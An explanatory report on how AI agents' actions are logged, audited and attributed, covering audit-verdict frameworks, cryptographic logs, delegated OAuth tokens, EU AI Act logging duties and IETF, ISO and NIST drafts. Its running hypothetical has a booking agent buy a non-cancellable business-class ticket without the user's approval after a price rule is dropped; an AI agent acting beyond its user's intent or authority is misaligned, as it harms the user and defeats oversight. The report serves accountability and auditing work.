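# Verifying what AI agents do, and who answers for it, in technical standards

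## What does it mean to verify an agent's behaviour and hold someone accountable for it?

An AI agent is software in which a model, usually a large language model, chooses and carries out actions towards a goal with limited human supervision. The international standard on AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, defines an agent more broadly, as any automated entity that senses its environment and acts to achieve goals. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) adopt this definition in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* Read literally, it nearly covers a thermostat, so they treat agency as a matter of degree. A program that reads invoices, matches them and raises exceptions with no approval in between has a high degree of agency, while a classifier that scores an application for a human to decide has very little.

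A language model on its own only produces text. It acts through tool calls, which are structured requests that name a piece of outside software, such as a payment system, a database or a file store, and the inputs to give it. Ordinary software around the model carries out each request and returns the result to the model for the next step. Each action involves the user the agent acts for, the developer that built the model or the agent, and the operator that runs it. An agent may also hand part of the work to another agent, possibly one run by a different company, and that agent may hand it on again. The delegation chain is the ordered list of those who passed authority on, from the user to the agent that acted.

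Verifying an agent's behaviour means establishing from evidence what the agent did and whether the rules allowed it. Holding someone accountable also requires tracing the action back to a party that has to answer for it.

### A cheap flight that turned out to be business class

Agents already buy airline tickets, at least in trials. FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026) describes a trial that four companies announced on 12 November 2026. An agent from Booked AI fetched live fares through Travelport, which connects airlines with sellers. The user approved a specific booking and price, Mastercard's system checked the payment against that approval, and a fourth company, Basis Theory, held the card number so that the agent never received it. Sellers have agents too. *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (Dent, 2026) describes one that books trips, concert tickets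 and restaurants.

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which such agents deal with one another. A user asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent. The user gets a flight, but the ticket is business class and non-cancellable. Any of the three agents could be at fault, and without records connecting the request, the hand-overs and the purchase, the user cannot tell whom to ask for a refund.

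The companies have their own concerns. The booking agency would want to show what request it received and what it passed on. Airlines need to know who or what is acting for the customer and what that agent may do, as Hoyles wrote for the airline association IATA in *How shopping and paying for travel is changing*. Payment firms face the same uncertainty. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in 2025, starts from the problem of proving that a user authorised a particular purchase, that the agent's request reflects what the user meant, and that someone identifiable answers for a wrong transaction. One airline, United (2026), announced on 11 November that it would restrict unauthorised third-party agents, and gave "unintended purchases" as one reason.

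An auditor is whoever examines the records and reaches a verdict, whether a regulator, an outside firm, an internal team or another agent. Kühlewind and Birkholz's design keeps separate records for conversations, actions, delegations and changes of permission. The auditor determines whether the recorded behaviour matched both the user's intent and the authorisation in force at the time. If the user's agent had permission to spend €3,000, a business-class ticket may be within its authority but nothing like what the user wanted. The user's intent can also be unclear, since "cheap" does not specify a price. Mills (2026), in *Seeking Value*, gives a corporate example in which a request to book a trip "within company policy" does not specify whose policy applies or which restrictions govern the booking.

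### Accountability, auditability and auditing

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) distinguishes three terms that people often use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, which is met when an auditor can determine whether a system complied with policy and assign responsibility if it did not. Auditability makes this possible, and a system has it when it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence. Auditing is the process of reconstructing the behaviour, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. The paper's central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. Auditability does not guarantee accountability, however, since a company can keep excellent records that nobody examines.

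*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) extends auditability to an agent's decisions as well as its actions, and advises developers to log reasoning traces and rejected plans. Nian and colleagues include only actions that matter to some policy, such as tool calls, approvals and delegations. In the flight example, their narrower record would be enough to find out which agent ordered business class, but finding out why might well require the wider one.

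Monitoring, or observability, means watching a system as it runs, typically through dashboards and traces. It can alert the booking agency that its agent made a purchase, but the trace may not record an approval or identify the caller, and it may not be protected against later edits. Testing before deployment examines code, configuration and behaviour in trials, so it cannot establish what the agent did on a particular day after deployment. Blocking forbidden actions at run time prevents some harm, but the actions that are allowed still need a trace.

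Alignment, the effort to make a model pursue the goals people intend, makes a bad purchase less likely. Nian and colleagues argue that auditing remains important even when models are well aligned, because many failures come from outside the model, through changed services, updated components, human approvals or the combination of several agents. In the flight example, three well-behaved models could still produce the wrong ticket if the agency's software lost a price limit between one message and the next.

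### Hashes, signatures and access tokens

Companies in a dispute need evidence that the other side can check. Most proposals for auditing agents build it from the same few parts.

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length string that serves as its fingerprint. Changing "economy" to "business" in a booking record produces a completely different fingerprint, and there is no practical way to find two different records with the same one. If each record also contains the hash of the record before it, the records form a hash chain, and an edited record no longer matches the hash stored in the next one. But a hash does not identify anyone, and an operator that holds the whole log could alter a record and recompute the rest of the chain.

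A digital signature ties a record to the holder of a key. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. The check fails if even one character of the record has changed since signing. The airline can therefore verify the agency's signed records without trusting the agency's database. A valid signature doesn't prove that a record is true, because the agency could sign a false one.

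An access token is a credential that software presents to show that it may make a request. In an example from Kühlewind and Birkholz, an authorisation server issues a token to "agent-42" for use at one calendar service. The token permits the agent to write calendar entries, lists the user the authority came from, and carries an expiry time. A token's scope is the set of actions it permits. If the token in the flight example had only the scope "book flights", the business-class ticket would fall within it. The token would limit the price only if somebody had included a price limit in it.

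### The five-part verdict

Nian and colleagues write the result of a defensible audit as

$$V = (s, c, \nu, r, \sigma)$$

Here $s$ is the action under audit, $c$ is the context in which it occurred, and $\nu$ is the finding, "comply" or "violate", under a stated policy. $r$ is the responsible component or chain of components, and $\sigma$ is the guarantee that protects the supporting record. Each element depends on a different condition of the system. In the flight example, suppose the user's agent had passed on a rule that any fare above €300 needs the user's approval first. A complete verdict might then look like this.

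| Element | Condition it needs | Possible finding for the flight |
|---|---|---|
| $s$, action | Action recoverability | The agency's agent ordered a non-cancellable business-class ticket for €2,140 |
| $c$, context | Lifecycle coverage | An economy fare expired during checkout; the agent searched again and took the next offer without asking the user |
| $\nu$, policy verdict | Policy checkability | Violation: the fare exceeded €300 and no approval came first |
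| $r$, responsible party | Responsibility attribution | The agency's agent, which had received the rule from the user's agent, which acted for the user |
| $\sigma$, integrity guarantee | Evidence integrity | Each company signed its records as it made them, and outsiders can check the signatures |

A log that shows only that a booking took place cannot supply $s$. Nian and colleagues measure coverage, the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, and fidelity, the average share of necessary fields kept for each recorded action. If an auditor needs the carrier, passenger, price, fare class and cancellation terms to reconstruct the purchase, and the agency logged the purchase but kept only the carrier and passenger, coverage is 1 and fidelity is 0.4.

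Without $c$, the auditor sees an expensive ticket and cannot tell whether the agent bought it after the user approved, after the user refused, or without asking. The auditor cannot reach a policy verdict from the record if nobody stated a rule that a machine can check, or if the log lacks a field that the rule needs. For $r$, the airline's log may record only the agency's agent. This is one of three links, and it doesn't show whether the €300 rule ever reached the agency. Even a full chain identifies only components, and which company has to pay is a separate legal question.

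A gap in any of these four elements leaves the verdict incomplete. A gap in $\sigma$ also matters in a different way, because the other three can look complete and still be worthless if the agency could edit its log after the complaint arrived. Signing the log at that point helps little, because the signature protects the record only from then on.

The paper formally defines an execution as auditable when the measures for all five conditions reach thresholds set for each deployment. It gives no method for choosing these thresholds, so two auditors could disagree about the same log without either making a mistake.

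### Are five conditions enough?

Nian and colleagues argue that none of the five conditions is redundant, because each can fail while the other four hold. They also argue that the list is complete, because any sixth candidate either reduces to one of the five or is a constraint on how to design an audit. They treat timeliness as part of policy checkability, since it concerns the delay before a violation becomes detectable, and interpretability as largely part of action recoverability. They treat privacy as a design constraint. They concede that this reasoning is informal and that they have no proof of completeness. They also have not demonstrated a full audit in which one deployed system meets all five conditions.

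The argument is also partly circular. The five conditions are enough for a verdict with five slots because they fill those slots, but the flight example shows that such a verdict can omit things a disputing customer would care about.

One of them is the auditor. Suppose the booking agency investigates the complaint with a second agent, built on the same model as the one that bought the ticket. Whatever the first agent misread, the second may misread too. Ghanem and Al-Bander put this into a formula borrowed from reliability engineering. Let $\gamma$ be the probability that a shared component makes every reviewer miss a fault, and $q$ the probability that a reviewer otherwise misses it independently. The fault then escapes $k$ reviewers with probability

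$$\gamma + (1-\gamma)\,q^k$$

If we arbitrarily set $\gamma = 0.3$ and $q = 0.2$, one reviewer misses the fault 44% of the time and a thousand reviewers still miss it 30% of the time. Nian and colleagues calculate that a conventional internal audit that uses a second agent and the provider's logs finds 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. That figure follows from parameters they chose, not from measurements of real audits, but the miss rate cannot fall below $\gamma$ whatever the parameters are. They could answer that auditability is a property of the audited system, while the auditor's independence is not. That is consistent with their definitions, but it means the five conditions make a system auditable without ensuring that the auditor's verdict is defensible.

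Omissions are harder to deal with. A record can be authentic and still cover too little, as Ghanem and Al-Bander show with a register of 3,413 public addresses. The provider had to exclude 82 addresses because their readings may have been partial; for 74 of those, the reading had stopped exactly at the instrument's size limit. A truncated reading can still be correctly hashed and signed. The coverage measures in *Auditable Agents* are meant to catch such gaps, but they compare the log with what actually happened, and the auditor usually has only the log. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that their measure for the phases of a run cannot by itself distinguish a phase that never occurred from one that nobody recorded. If the agency's log contains no approval, the agent may never have asked, or the answer may not have been logged. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that every important record state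 whether the observation finished, what population it came from and what it excluded. This helps with gaps left in good faith, but much less with a company that prefers not to record, a case that Kühlewind and Birkholz say their architecture does not solve.

Knowing which agent called which also doesn't establish what caused the outcome. If the user's agent dropped the €300 rule but the agency's agent would have ignored it anyway, correcting either error alone would have changed nothing, so it would be wrong to single out either agent as the culprit. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for investigating adverse events involving several agents, argues that certified evidence and causal analysis are useful only together. Without certified evidence, anyone who edits the log can frame someone else.

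A verdict can also miss the user's intent, because it measures conduct against a stated policy. If the user's agent had translated "cheap" into "under €3,000", every element of $V$ could be present, signed and marked "comply", and the user would still have the wrong ticket. The five conditions look necessary for a sound verdict on an agent's action and make a good checklist, but the argument that they are sufficient fails.

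### Laws, standards, guidance and drafts

Proposals in this field come from documents that differ greatly in authority. A law, of which the EU AI Act is the main example here, binds those it covers, and authorities or courts can enforce it. A published standard, such as ISO/IEC 42006 for bodies that certify AI management systems, is a specification that a standards body has agreed through a formal procedure. Organisations follow standards by choice unless a law, a regulator or a contract makes them compulsory. Voluntary guidance recommends practices and can be quite loose. Ghanem and Al-Bander observe that the British government's 2026 risk toolkit for public-sector AI calls for testing by people independent of the project team and for logs that make a system auditable, but doesn't specify how independent those people should be or how much a log proves. AP2 falls somewhere between these categories,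 since companies can already use the protocol but working groups of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication, are still standardising it.

An Internet-Draft has the least standing of all. It is a working document that individuals or groups submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, and it expires after six months unless a new version replaces it. The flight example comes from such a draft. Its first version, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (2026), dates from May and was due to expire on 19 November. The second appeared on 7 September and expires on 11 March 2027. Between the two versions, Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked the IETF for a session to form a working group on the subject, and the IETF declined on 6 July.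 The September version remains an individual submission, and the field names in its sample records are still placeholders.

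## What do laws and standards already require, and who is writing new ones?

The EU AI Act imposes detailed duties to log what an AI system does, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or serves a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring, education, border control or policing. Booking flights is not on the list, so none of the three companies in the flight example would have to keep a log under these rules.

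### The logging duties in the EU AI Act

Article 12 requires developers to build high-risk systems that can automatically record events throughout their lifetime. These records must help identify situations in which the system presents a risk or has changed substantially, help the developer monitor the system after sale, and help the operator monitor it in use. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, the records must include at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The article has no such list for other high-risk systems, so their developers have to work out which events are relevant.

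Articles 19 and 26 require developers and operators each to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions must keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires. Under Article 13, the developer's instructions must explain, where relevant, how the operator can collect, store and interpret the logs. Under Article 21, the developer must give authorities access to the logs on a reasoned request. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

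None of this applies yet. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The 2026 amendments (the Digital Omnibus on AI) moved that date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission had proposed the delay largely because the technical standards companies need for compliance were late.

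The Act never mentions AI agents. Its definition of an AI system, which allows for "varying levels of autonomy", is broad enough to include them, but the Act classifies systems by purpose, and a general-purpose agent can be used for many purposes. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the developer's duties. A company that uses a general-purpose agent to rank job applicants would therefore have to make sure that the agent meets Article 12, even though the company may have no access to the model or the software around it.

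Delegation causes a further problem because Articles 12, 19 and 26 are about one system and whoever controls its logs. If the recruiting agent asks another company's agent to check a candidate's qualifications, that company may hold the only record of the check, and whether it must keep one depends on whether its own agent counts as high-risk. The three articles don't require the two logs to share an identifier, nor do they require signatures or hash chains. Article 15 requires systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use or outputs, but this does little to stop an operator from editing its own log.

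Six months can also be too short a time to keep logs. An applicant who learns of possible discrimination seven months after a rejection might find that the company has already deleted the log. That deletion would be lawful unless the authorities thought recruitment called for a longer period. Liability law would then determine who bears the loss, and the AI Act leaves liability largely to other legislation.

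### Standards for logging AI systems

Standards could supply the detail that Article 12 leaves out. The best known is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, against which companies can be certified. It is a management system standard, so certification covers how an organisation runs its AI work, and the auditor may not have examined what a particular agent did. Under control A.6.2.8, the organisation decides at which stages of a system's life to keep event logs, at minimum while the system is in use. The control does not prescribe a record format, and an organisation may leave controls out if it can justify the omission.

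ISO/IEC 24970, which ISO circulated as a draft international standard in 2025, sets out common capabilities and requirements for logging events in AI systems. It includes an information model, which is a shared description of what a log entry contains. The draft covers AI systems in general, so a standard way to describe a hand-over between two companies' agents would probably have to come from elsewhere.

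In Europe, the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are drafting prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight, the subjects of Articles 12 to 14 of the EU's AI Act. If the standard is finished and the Commission publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal as a harmonised standard, companies that follow it will be presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. Following the draft gives no such presumption. Companies can also comply without using the standard, but they then have to show that their own method meets the requirements.

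ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, has gone further on security. Its technical specification TS 104 223, published in April 2025, grew out of a British government code of practice and sets baseline security requirements for AI systems. ETSI has since made it a full European Standard, EN 304 223, first published in December 2025. The specification requires operators to log system and user actions to support compliance, incident investigations and the repair of vulnerabilities. It also calls for an audit log of changes to system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before any user's request. If the booking agency in the flight example had dropped a rule about price limits from its agent's instructions the day before, this log would show the change, while a record of the booking alone would not.

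### Eleven requirements from eleven frameworks

The most ambitious attempt to combine these sources comes from an Internet-Draft. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026), in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, propose a signed data format for what an agent was told, what it reasoned and what it did. To justify the contents, they compare eleven frameworks:

- three EU laws: the AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act on the security of digital products, and the NIS2 directive on the security of essential services;
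- the standards ISO/IEC 42001 and ETSI TS 104 223;
- PCI DSS, the security standard of the payment card industry;
- the SOC 2 criteria, against which accountants examine service companies;
- FedRAMP, the US programme for approving cloud services for federal agencies;
- an American handbook for bank examiners, German test criteria for AI in finance, and a NIST publication on attacks against machine learning.

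They extract eleven categories of requirement, which they treat as the minimum that a record format must support.

| Category | What it calls for | How the draft's format provides it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Automatic logging | The system records events without manual entry | A list of entries for each session |
| 2. Timestamps | The time of each event, from synchronised clocks | A time field in every entry |
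| 3. Actor identification | Which person or process acted | A contributor label (human, AI, mixed or unknown) and an optional model name |
| 4. Event type | What happened, such as a deletion or a changed system prompt | Entry types such as tool call, tool result and reasoning |
| 5. Inputs and outputs | Prompts and responses | Message entries, plus the inputs and results of tool calls |
| 6. Retention | From 6 months under the AI Act to 30 under FedRAMP | No field; a recommendation of at least 12 months |
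| 7. Tamper evidence | Protection against unauthorised changes | A digital signature and a content hash |
| 8. Incident response | Records that help to meet deadlines, such as NIS2's 24 hours for a first notice | Entries that investigators can search by time, type or tool |
| 9. Anomaly detection | Signs of unusual or risky behaviour | Error flags, token counts, and calls paired with their results |
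| 10. Human oversight | Records that a person can review | Reasoning entries, where the model's reasoning is available |
| 11. Traceability | Enough to reconstruct events and versions | Session and parent identifiers, model version and code revision |

The list is sensible, and most of it would help an auditor in the flight case. The claim that these requirements recur across "all or most" frameworks has weaker support. Birkholz and colleagues attribute automatic logging to all eleven frameworks but cite only six. No other category's table cites more than four. They cite the NIST publication for none of the categories, and they mention the German criteria only in a later passage on finance.

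Some of the citations do not match the originals either. The draft attributes the quotation "Precise timestamps for each usage session" to Article 12(2) of the AI Act, but the Act contains no such phrase. The nearest provision, Article 12(3)(a), requires recording the start and end of each use of a biometric system, which is much looser than requiring a timestamp on every event. The draft also cites Article 19 instead of Article 21 for the authorities' right to see logs, and it matches its digital signature to Article 19, which deals only with keeping logs.

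The draft cites Requirement 10.5 of PCI DSS version 4.0 for tamper-proof audit trails, but that number comes from the previous version. In version 4.0, Requirement 10.3 covers the protection of logs and 10.5 covers retention. This error is minor because the duty exists. The draft's use of the card industry's guidance on AI matters more. The guidance recommends that logs be sufficient to audit prompts and reasoning "where possible". Birkholz and colleagues list this under requirements, although a company could disregard it and still pass a PCI DSS assessment. They also quote SOC 2 criterion CC7.2 as calling for a complete, chronological record of user actions and system responses, but the criterion is about monitoring systems for anomalies.

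The draft's status column correctly lists the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act as in force, but it can also mislead, because the AI Act's logging duties and most of the Cyber Resilience Act's obligations start to apply only in December 2027. The recommended 12 months of storage would meet the PCI DSS minimum but fall well short of FedRAMP's 12 months of active storage plus 18 months in an archive. The draft also defines numeric times as seconds since 1970 in one passage and as milliseconds in another, so software that followed the wrong passage would read a booking dated 28 May 2026 as 21 January 1970.

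These errors make the mapping unsafe to use as a compliance checklist. A company that relied on it might wrongly believe that the AI Act requires it to sign its logs. The format could still be useful, whether or not a law requires each field.

The larger problem is that none of the eleven categories covers delegation or the authority behind an action. Category 3 identifies the actor, but in the flight example all three agents would be labelled "AI", and the records would still not show the order in which the companies passed the task on or what permission each one held. The omission is understandable, because most of the frameworks date from before agents were common and assume a person or a program acting inside one organisation.

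Two of the frameworks, NIS2 and PCI DSS, would probably bind someone in the flight example. NIS2 covers commercial airlines, but its reporting duties concern serious security incidents, and an unwanted business-class ticket is not one. Banks and card networks impose PCI DSS by contract on businesses that handle card data. It requires logs of access to that data, which could help establish which software used the user's card and when, but not whether the user had approved the fare. Where a specialist firm holds the card number, as Basis Theory did in the Travelport trial, much of the agent's activity may fall outside PCI DSS.

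### Voluntary work in the United States

The main American effort comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that publishes technical guidance and does not regulate. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) began in February under its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which used the acronym CAISI at the time and CAISSI by October 2026. The initiative has three parts: voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standards, work with developers on open protocols that let agents interoperate, and research into agent security and identity. Its announcement also lists "U.S. dominance at the technological frontier" as an aim, so its purpose is partly commercial.

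The work closest to auditing is a draft concept paper from another part of NIST, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds demonstrations of security technology with companies. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose a project on applying existing identity standards to agents and ask the public a list of questions, two of them about auditing. The first is how to ensure that agents log their actions and intent in tamper-proof records that others can verify. The second is how to achieve non-repudiation, meaning that a party cannot later credibly deny an action, and how to link each action to a human authorisation.

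"Tamper-proof" is hard to achieve because the hashes and signatures described earlier reveal changes but do not prevent them. Logging intent is even harder. An agent can sign its stated reason for buying a ticket, but the signature cannot show that this reason led to the purchase. Non-repudiation is also difficult because a signature only ties an action to a key, and a company could still argue that someone had stolen the key or that the user never gave approval.

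Booth and colleagues' paper is meant to collect comments and offers no answers yet. The project would begin with agents inside enterprises, where one organisation can see and control both the agents and the systems they use. A later phase might cover external agents from untrusted sources. The initial scope would therefore include a company's own travel-booking agent using the company's own systems, but would mostly exclude the flight example, because its agents belong to different organisations.

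The public comment period ran from 5 February to 2 April 2026 and drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference listing *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The listing describes the demonstration project as planned. The intended product is a practice guide with worked examples built from commercially available technology. Separately, CAISI asked for information on securing agents, and the law firm Pillsbury (2026) lists monitoring, logging and incident response among the topics. Pillsbury notes that none of this is binding, but that NIST frameworks often influence what government buyers and financial supervisors expect. A company could therefore come under pressure to keep agent logs well before any American law required it.

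### Where the IETF proposals stand

Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, so a draft's existence is not evidence of support. A proposal gains standing when a working group adopts it. The group then revises it in public and, if participants broadly agree, sends it to the IETF's leadership for approval and publication in the RFC series, which contains the internet's standards. The file names of adopted drafts begin with "draft-ietf", while those of individual drafts usually have an author's name in place of "ietf". The format from Birkholz and colleagues is labeled "Standards Track", but this indicates only the status its authors hope it will reach.

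Birkholz and colleagues sought a working group for their proposal at the IETF's meeting in Shenzhen, in a 16 March session that directs new proposals to suitable groups (IETF agenda, 2026). In their slides, they asked for a narrow working group of their own or, as a second choice, a place in the existing vCon group, which is standardising a file format for recorded conversations such as contact-centre calls. They also promised "cryptographic proof that recorded = actual behavior", which no signature can provide.

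In May, Kühlewind and Birkholz tried a broader route with their auditing architecture. Kühlewind's message to an IETF mailing list, *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* (2026), included a draft charter for a working group. The group would have written deployment guidance and extended existing protocols to carry audit information between companies. In the formal request that followed, Kühlewind described most of this work as adapting existing technology, with only the data model for audit records being wholly new. The request also named six groups whose technology overlapped with the plan, including those responsible for remote attestation and for OAuth, a widely used system for access tokens. The IETF refused the request in July, and the request's public history gives no reason. The overlap may have counted against the plan, but that is a guess.

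The subject therefore had no session of its own when the IETF met in Vienna later that month. The meeting held five exploratory sessions on possible new work, and three of them concerned agents, according to the IETF's *IETF 126 Highlights* (2026). One was about how agents find each other, and another was about gateways between them. The third, agentproto, was about how agents communicate and came closest to auditing.

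The draft *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) report a show of hands in which 154 people favoured forming a working group with the proposed charter and 51 opposed it. However, only 38 thought the initial scope was correct, while 124 did not. 137 people said they would write or review drafts and 42 said they would implement the protocols, which suggests more interest in writing specifications than in implementing them. The polls do not bind the IETF, and discussion of the charter moved to a mailing list.

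Several participants in Vienna raised accountability. Naveed Ihsanullah noted that the charter gave auditability as a motive, but said audits are worth building only if someone can identify who was responsible for an agent. Login credentials expire, so Ihsanullah asked whether the group would provide for a lasting record of ownership or assume that others would. Altanai Bisht objected that the charter put the security of agents' behaviour entirely out of scope, and argued that the protocol should at least carry audit signals so that applications can detect misuse. Stephen Farrell was more sceptical. He thought the authorisation information that agents would have to pass around was very complicated, saw no proof that anyone could handle it safely, and suggested waiting until others had produced that proof. Farrell's caution seems reasonable for the protocol as a whole, but it is a weaker argument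 against agreeing on a few shared record fields, which companies could try out at much lower risk.

The conversation-record format fared somewhat better. Birkholz and Thomas McCarthy-Howe presented it to the vCon group on 22 July as a possible extension. The IETF's vCon minutes (2026) record strong support from Jonathan Rosenberg, although he disliked having an extension for AI only. Rosenberg argued that human agents also reason and use tools, for example when they submit a customer form, so these elements belong in the main format. The group agreed that the authors would work with Rosenberg and others on how to fit the proposal and the main format together. It did not adopt the draft, and Rosenberg suggested that the group meet its current milestones before widening its charter. The February version of the draft expired on 29 August.

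Other individual drafts depend on the Birkholz format or compete with it. McCarthy-Howe (2026), in *vCon Agent Session*, proposes a way to carry agent records inside vCon files. According to the IETF's list of references, this draft cites the Birkholz format normatively, meaning that nobody can implement the draft without the format. The IETF does not normally publish an RFC until its normative references are ready too, so a delay to the format would also delay this draft. The architecture from Kühlewind and Birkholz depends on the format less, because it is only one possible format for recording what passes between user and agent.

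*The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) is a more direct competitor. It defines five types of audit, a record for each session, alerts, and a package of evidence for outside regulators. Birkholz and colleagues record what an agent said and did, whereas GAR is meant to prove that a session followed a declared intent and a procedure for escalating decisions to a human. Two companion drafts define the intent declaration and the escalation procedure, so a company that wanted GAR's evidence would have to adopt three unfinished specifications. Further proposals deal with identity and delegation. The IETF's materials for the Vienna meeting list several of these under its working group on software identity, including PEDIGREE, which covers delegation at each hop between agents.

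No working group had adopted any of these audit-record drafts by the end of the Vienna meeting, so the three companies in the flight example could each pick a different format, or none, without violating any agreed standard. The table lists the proposals alongside the laws and standards already described.

| Body | Document | Status | Binding force | Specific to agents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | In force; these duties apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Law, with fines | No; covers agents only in high-risk uses |
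| ISO/IEC | 42001, AI management systems | Published 2023 | Voluntary, unless a contract requires it | No |
| ISO/IEC | 24970, AI system logging | Draft international standard, 2025 | Voluntary | No |
| CEN and CENELEC | prEN 18229-1, logging, transparency and oversight | Draft European standard | None as a draft; could later support a presumption of legal compliance | No |
| ETSI | EN 304 223, successor to TS 104 223 | Published | Voluntary | No |
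| Payment card industry | PCI DSS 4.0.1 | In use | Contract | No |
| NIST | AI Agent Standards Initiative | Under way since February 2026 | None | Yes |
| NIST | Concept paper on agent identity | Draft; comments closed 2 April 2026 | None | Yes, inside enterprises |
| Individual authors at the IETF | Verifiable Agent Conversation Records | Expired 29 August 2026; vCon group discussing integration | None | Yes |
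| Individual authors at the IETF | Architecture for auditing delegation and interactions | Individual draft, valid to 11 March 2027; working group refused | None | Yes |
| Individual author at the IETF | vCon Agent Session | Individual draft, dated to expire 21 November 2026 | None | Yes |
| Individual authors at the IETF | Governance Audit Record | Individual draft, dated to expire 24 November 2026 | None | Yes |
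| IETF | agentproto working group | Proposed; charter under discussion after July 2026 | None | Yes |

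## How can an action be tied to an agent and to whoever authorised it?

An airline can trace a purchase to a particular agent only if that agent has a credential that nobody else uses. To trace it to the user as well, the airline needs evidence that the user gave the agent permission to buy. Often it gets neither, because users share their own passwords with agents. In NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future*, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo call this a common pattern. The post draws on public comments on the agency's concept paper.

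### Passwords and keys that several agents share

Suppose the user in the flight example had given the agent the password to their airline account. The airline's log would show that the user logged in and bought a business-class ticket, whichever of them had actually bought it. The user could blame the agent for the user's own purchase, and the airline could blame the user for the agent's. An agent that runs under an employee's account on a laptop causes the same problem, and it can also access everything the employee can.

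A static API key, which is a fixed string that software sends with every request, is no better. If the agency uses one key for ten agents, its log can show only that a purchase was made by one of the ten or by someone who copied the key. Keys are often easy to copy because people leave them in configuration files and logs. The agency also can't cut off one misbehaving agent without cutting off the other nine. An access token can at least limit what its holder may do, but the common kind is a bearer token, which works for whoever presents it.

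Giving each agent its own identifier helps only if the identifier can be traced to someone. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used way to connect models to tools, has let any client register itself with a server and receive credentials. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) warns that open registration creates large numbers of anonymous clients with no link to a developer or organisation. The airline's log might then show "client-8841" as the buyer without showing who runs it.

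### Acting as the user and acting for the user

An agent impersonates the user when it presents a credential that identifies only the user. It acts under delegation when the credential identifies both the agent and the user whose authority it is using. Services that receive only the user's credential log the agent's requests as if the user had made them, which South describes as a black hole for accountability. With delegation, an airline can record who authorised a purchase and which agent made it, and the user can withdraw the agent's access without changing a password.

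Delegation requires the service to authenticate the agent and, separately, to establish that the user logged in and agreed to delegate. If the airline only authenticated the agent, it would know that the booking agency's real agent had called, but not whether any customer had asked for a ticket.

### From the user's consent to the airline's server

OAuth, the usual system for delegating access on the web, already lets a calendar service read someone's flight itinerary without their airline password. It would work as follows for the user's agent in the flight example.

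1. The agent sends the user to an authorisation server, which checks identities and issues tokens.
2. The user logs in there and sees what the agent is asking for, such as permission to search for flights and book them. The agent never sees the password.
3. If the user agrees, the server gives the agent a one-time code, which the agent swaps for an access token. An extra check called PKCE stops anyone who intercepts the code from using it.
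4. The agent sends the token with each request to the booking agency, which checks the signature, the expiry time and the scope.

*AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for agents, points out that this design assumes that a person is present to consent and that there is a single hop from client to service. The flight example has a second hop, because the agency's agent has to buy the ticket from the airline. The agency could forward the token it received, but the airline would then see the request as coming from the user's agent, when the agency's agent was making it.

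Token exchange, which the IETF published as RFC 8693 in 2020, deals with this. The agency's agent sends the authorisation server the token it received, along with proof of its own identity. The server replies with a new token for use at the airline. Its `sub` field still identifies the user. Its `act` field, for "actor", identifies the agency's agent, and a second `act` nested inside that one identifies the user's agent.

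Suppose the user has allowed the agent to read a calendar and to search for and book flights costing up to €300. The two tokens might contain the following.

| Field | Meaning | User's agent, calling the agency | Agency's agent, calling the airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| `iss` | Issuer | `login.example` | `login.example` |
| `sub` | Source of the authority | `user-7` | `user-7` |
| `act` | Current actor, then earlier ones | `{"sub": "user-agent"}` | `{"sub": "agency-agent", "act": {"sub": "user-agent"}}` |
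| `aud` | Service that may accept the token | `agency.example` | `airline.example` |
| `scope` | Permitted actions | `flights.search flights.book` | `flights.book` |
| `authorization_details` | Finer limits | Any flight up to €300 | One economy ticket up to €300 |
| `exp` | Expiry | One hour after issue | Five minutes after issue |
| `cnf` | Key that the sender must hold | Key of the user's agent | Key of the agency's agent |

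The permission to read the calendar disappears at the first hop and the permission to search at the second. If $S_0$ is the set of actions the user allowed and $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the sets in the two tokens, then

$$S_2 \subseteq S_1 \subseteq S_0$$

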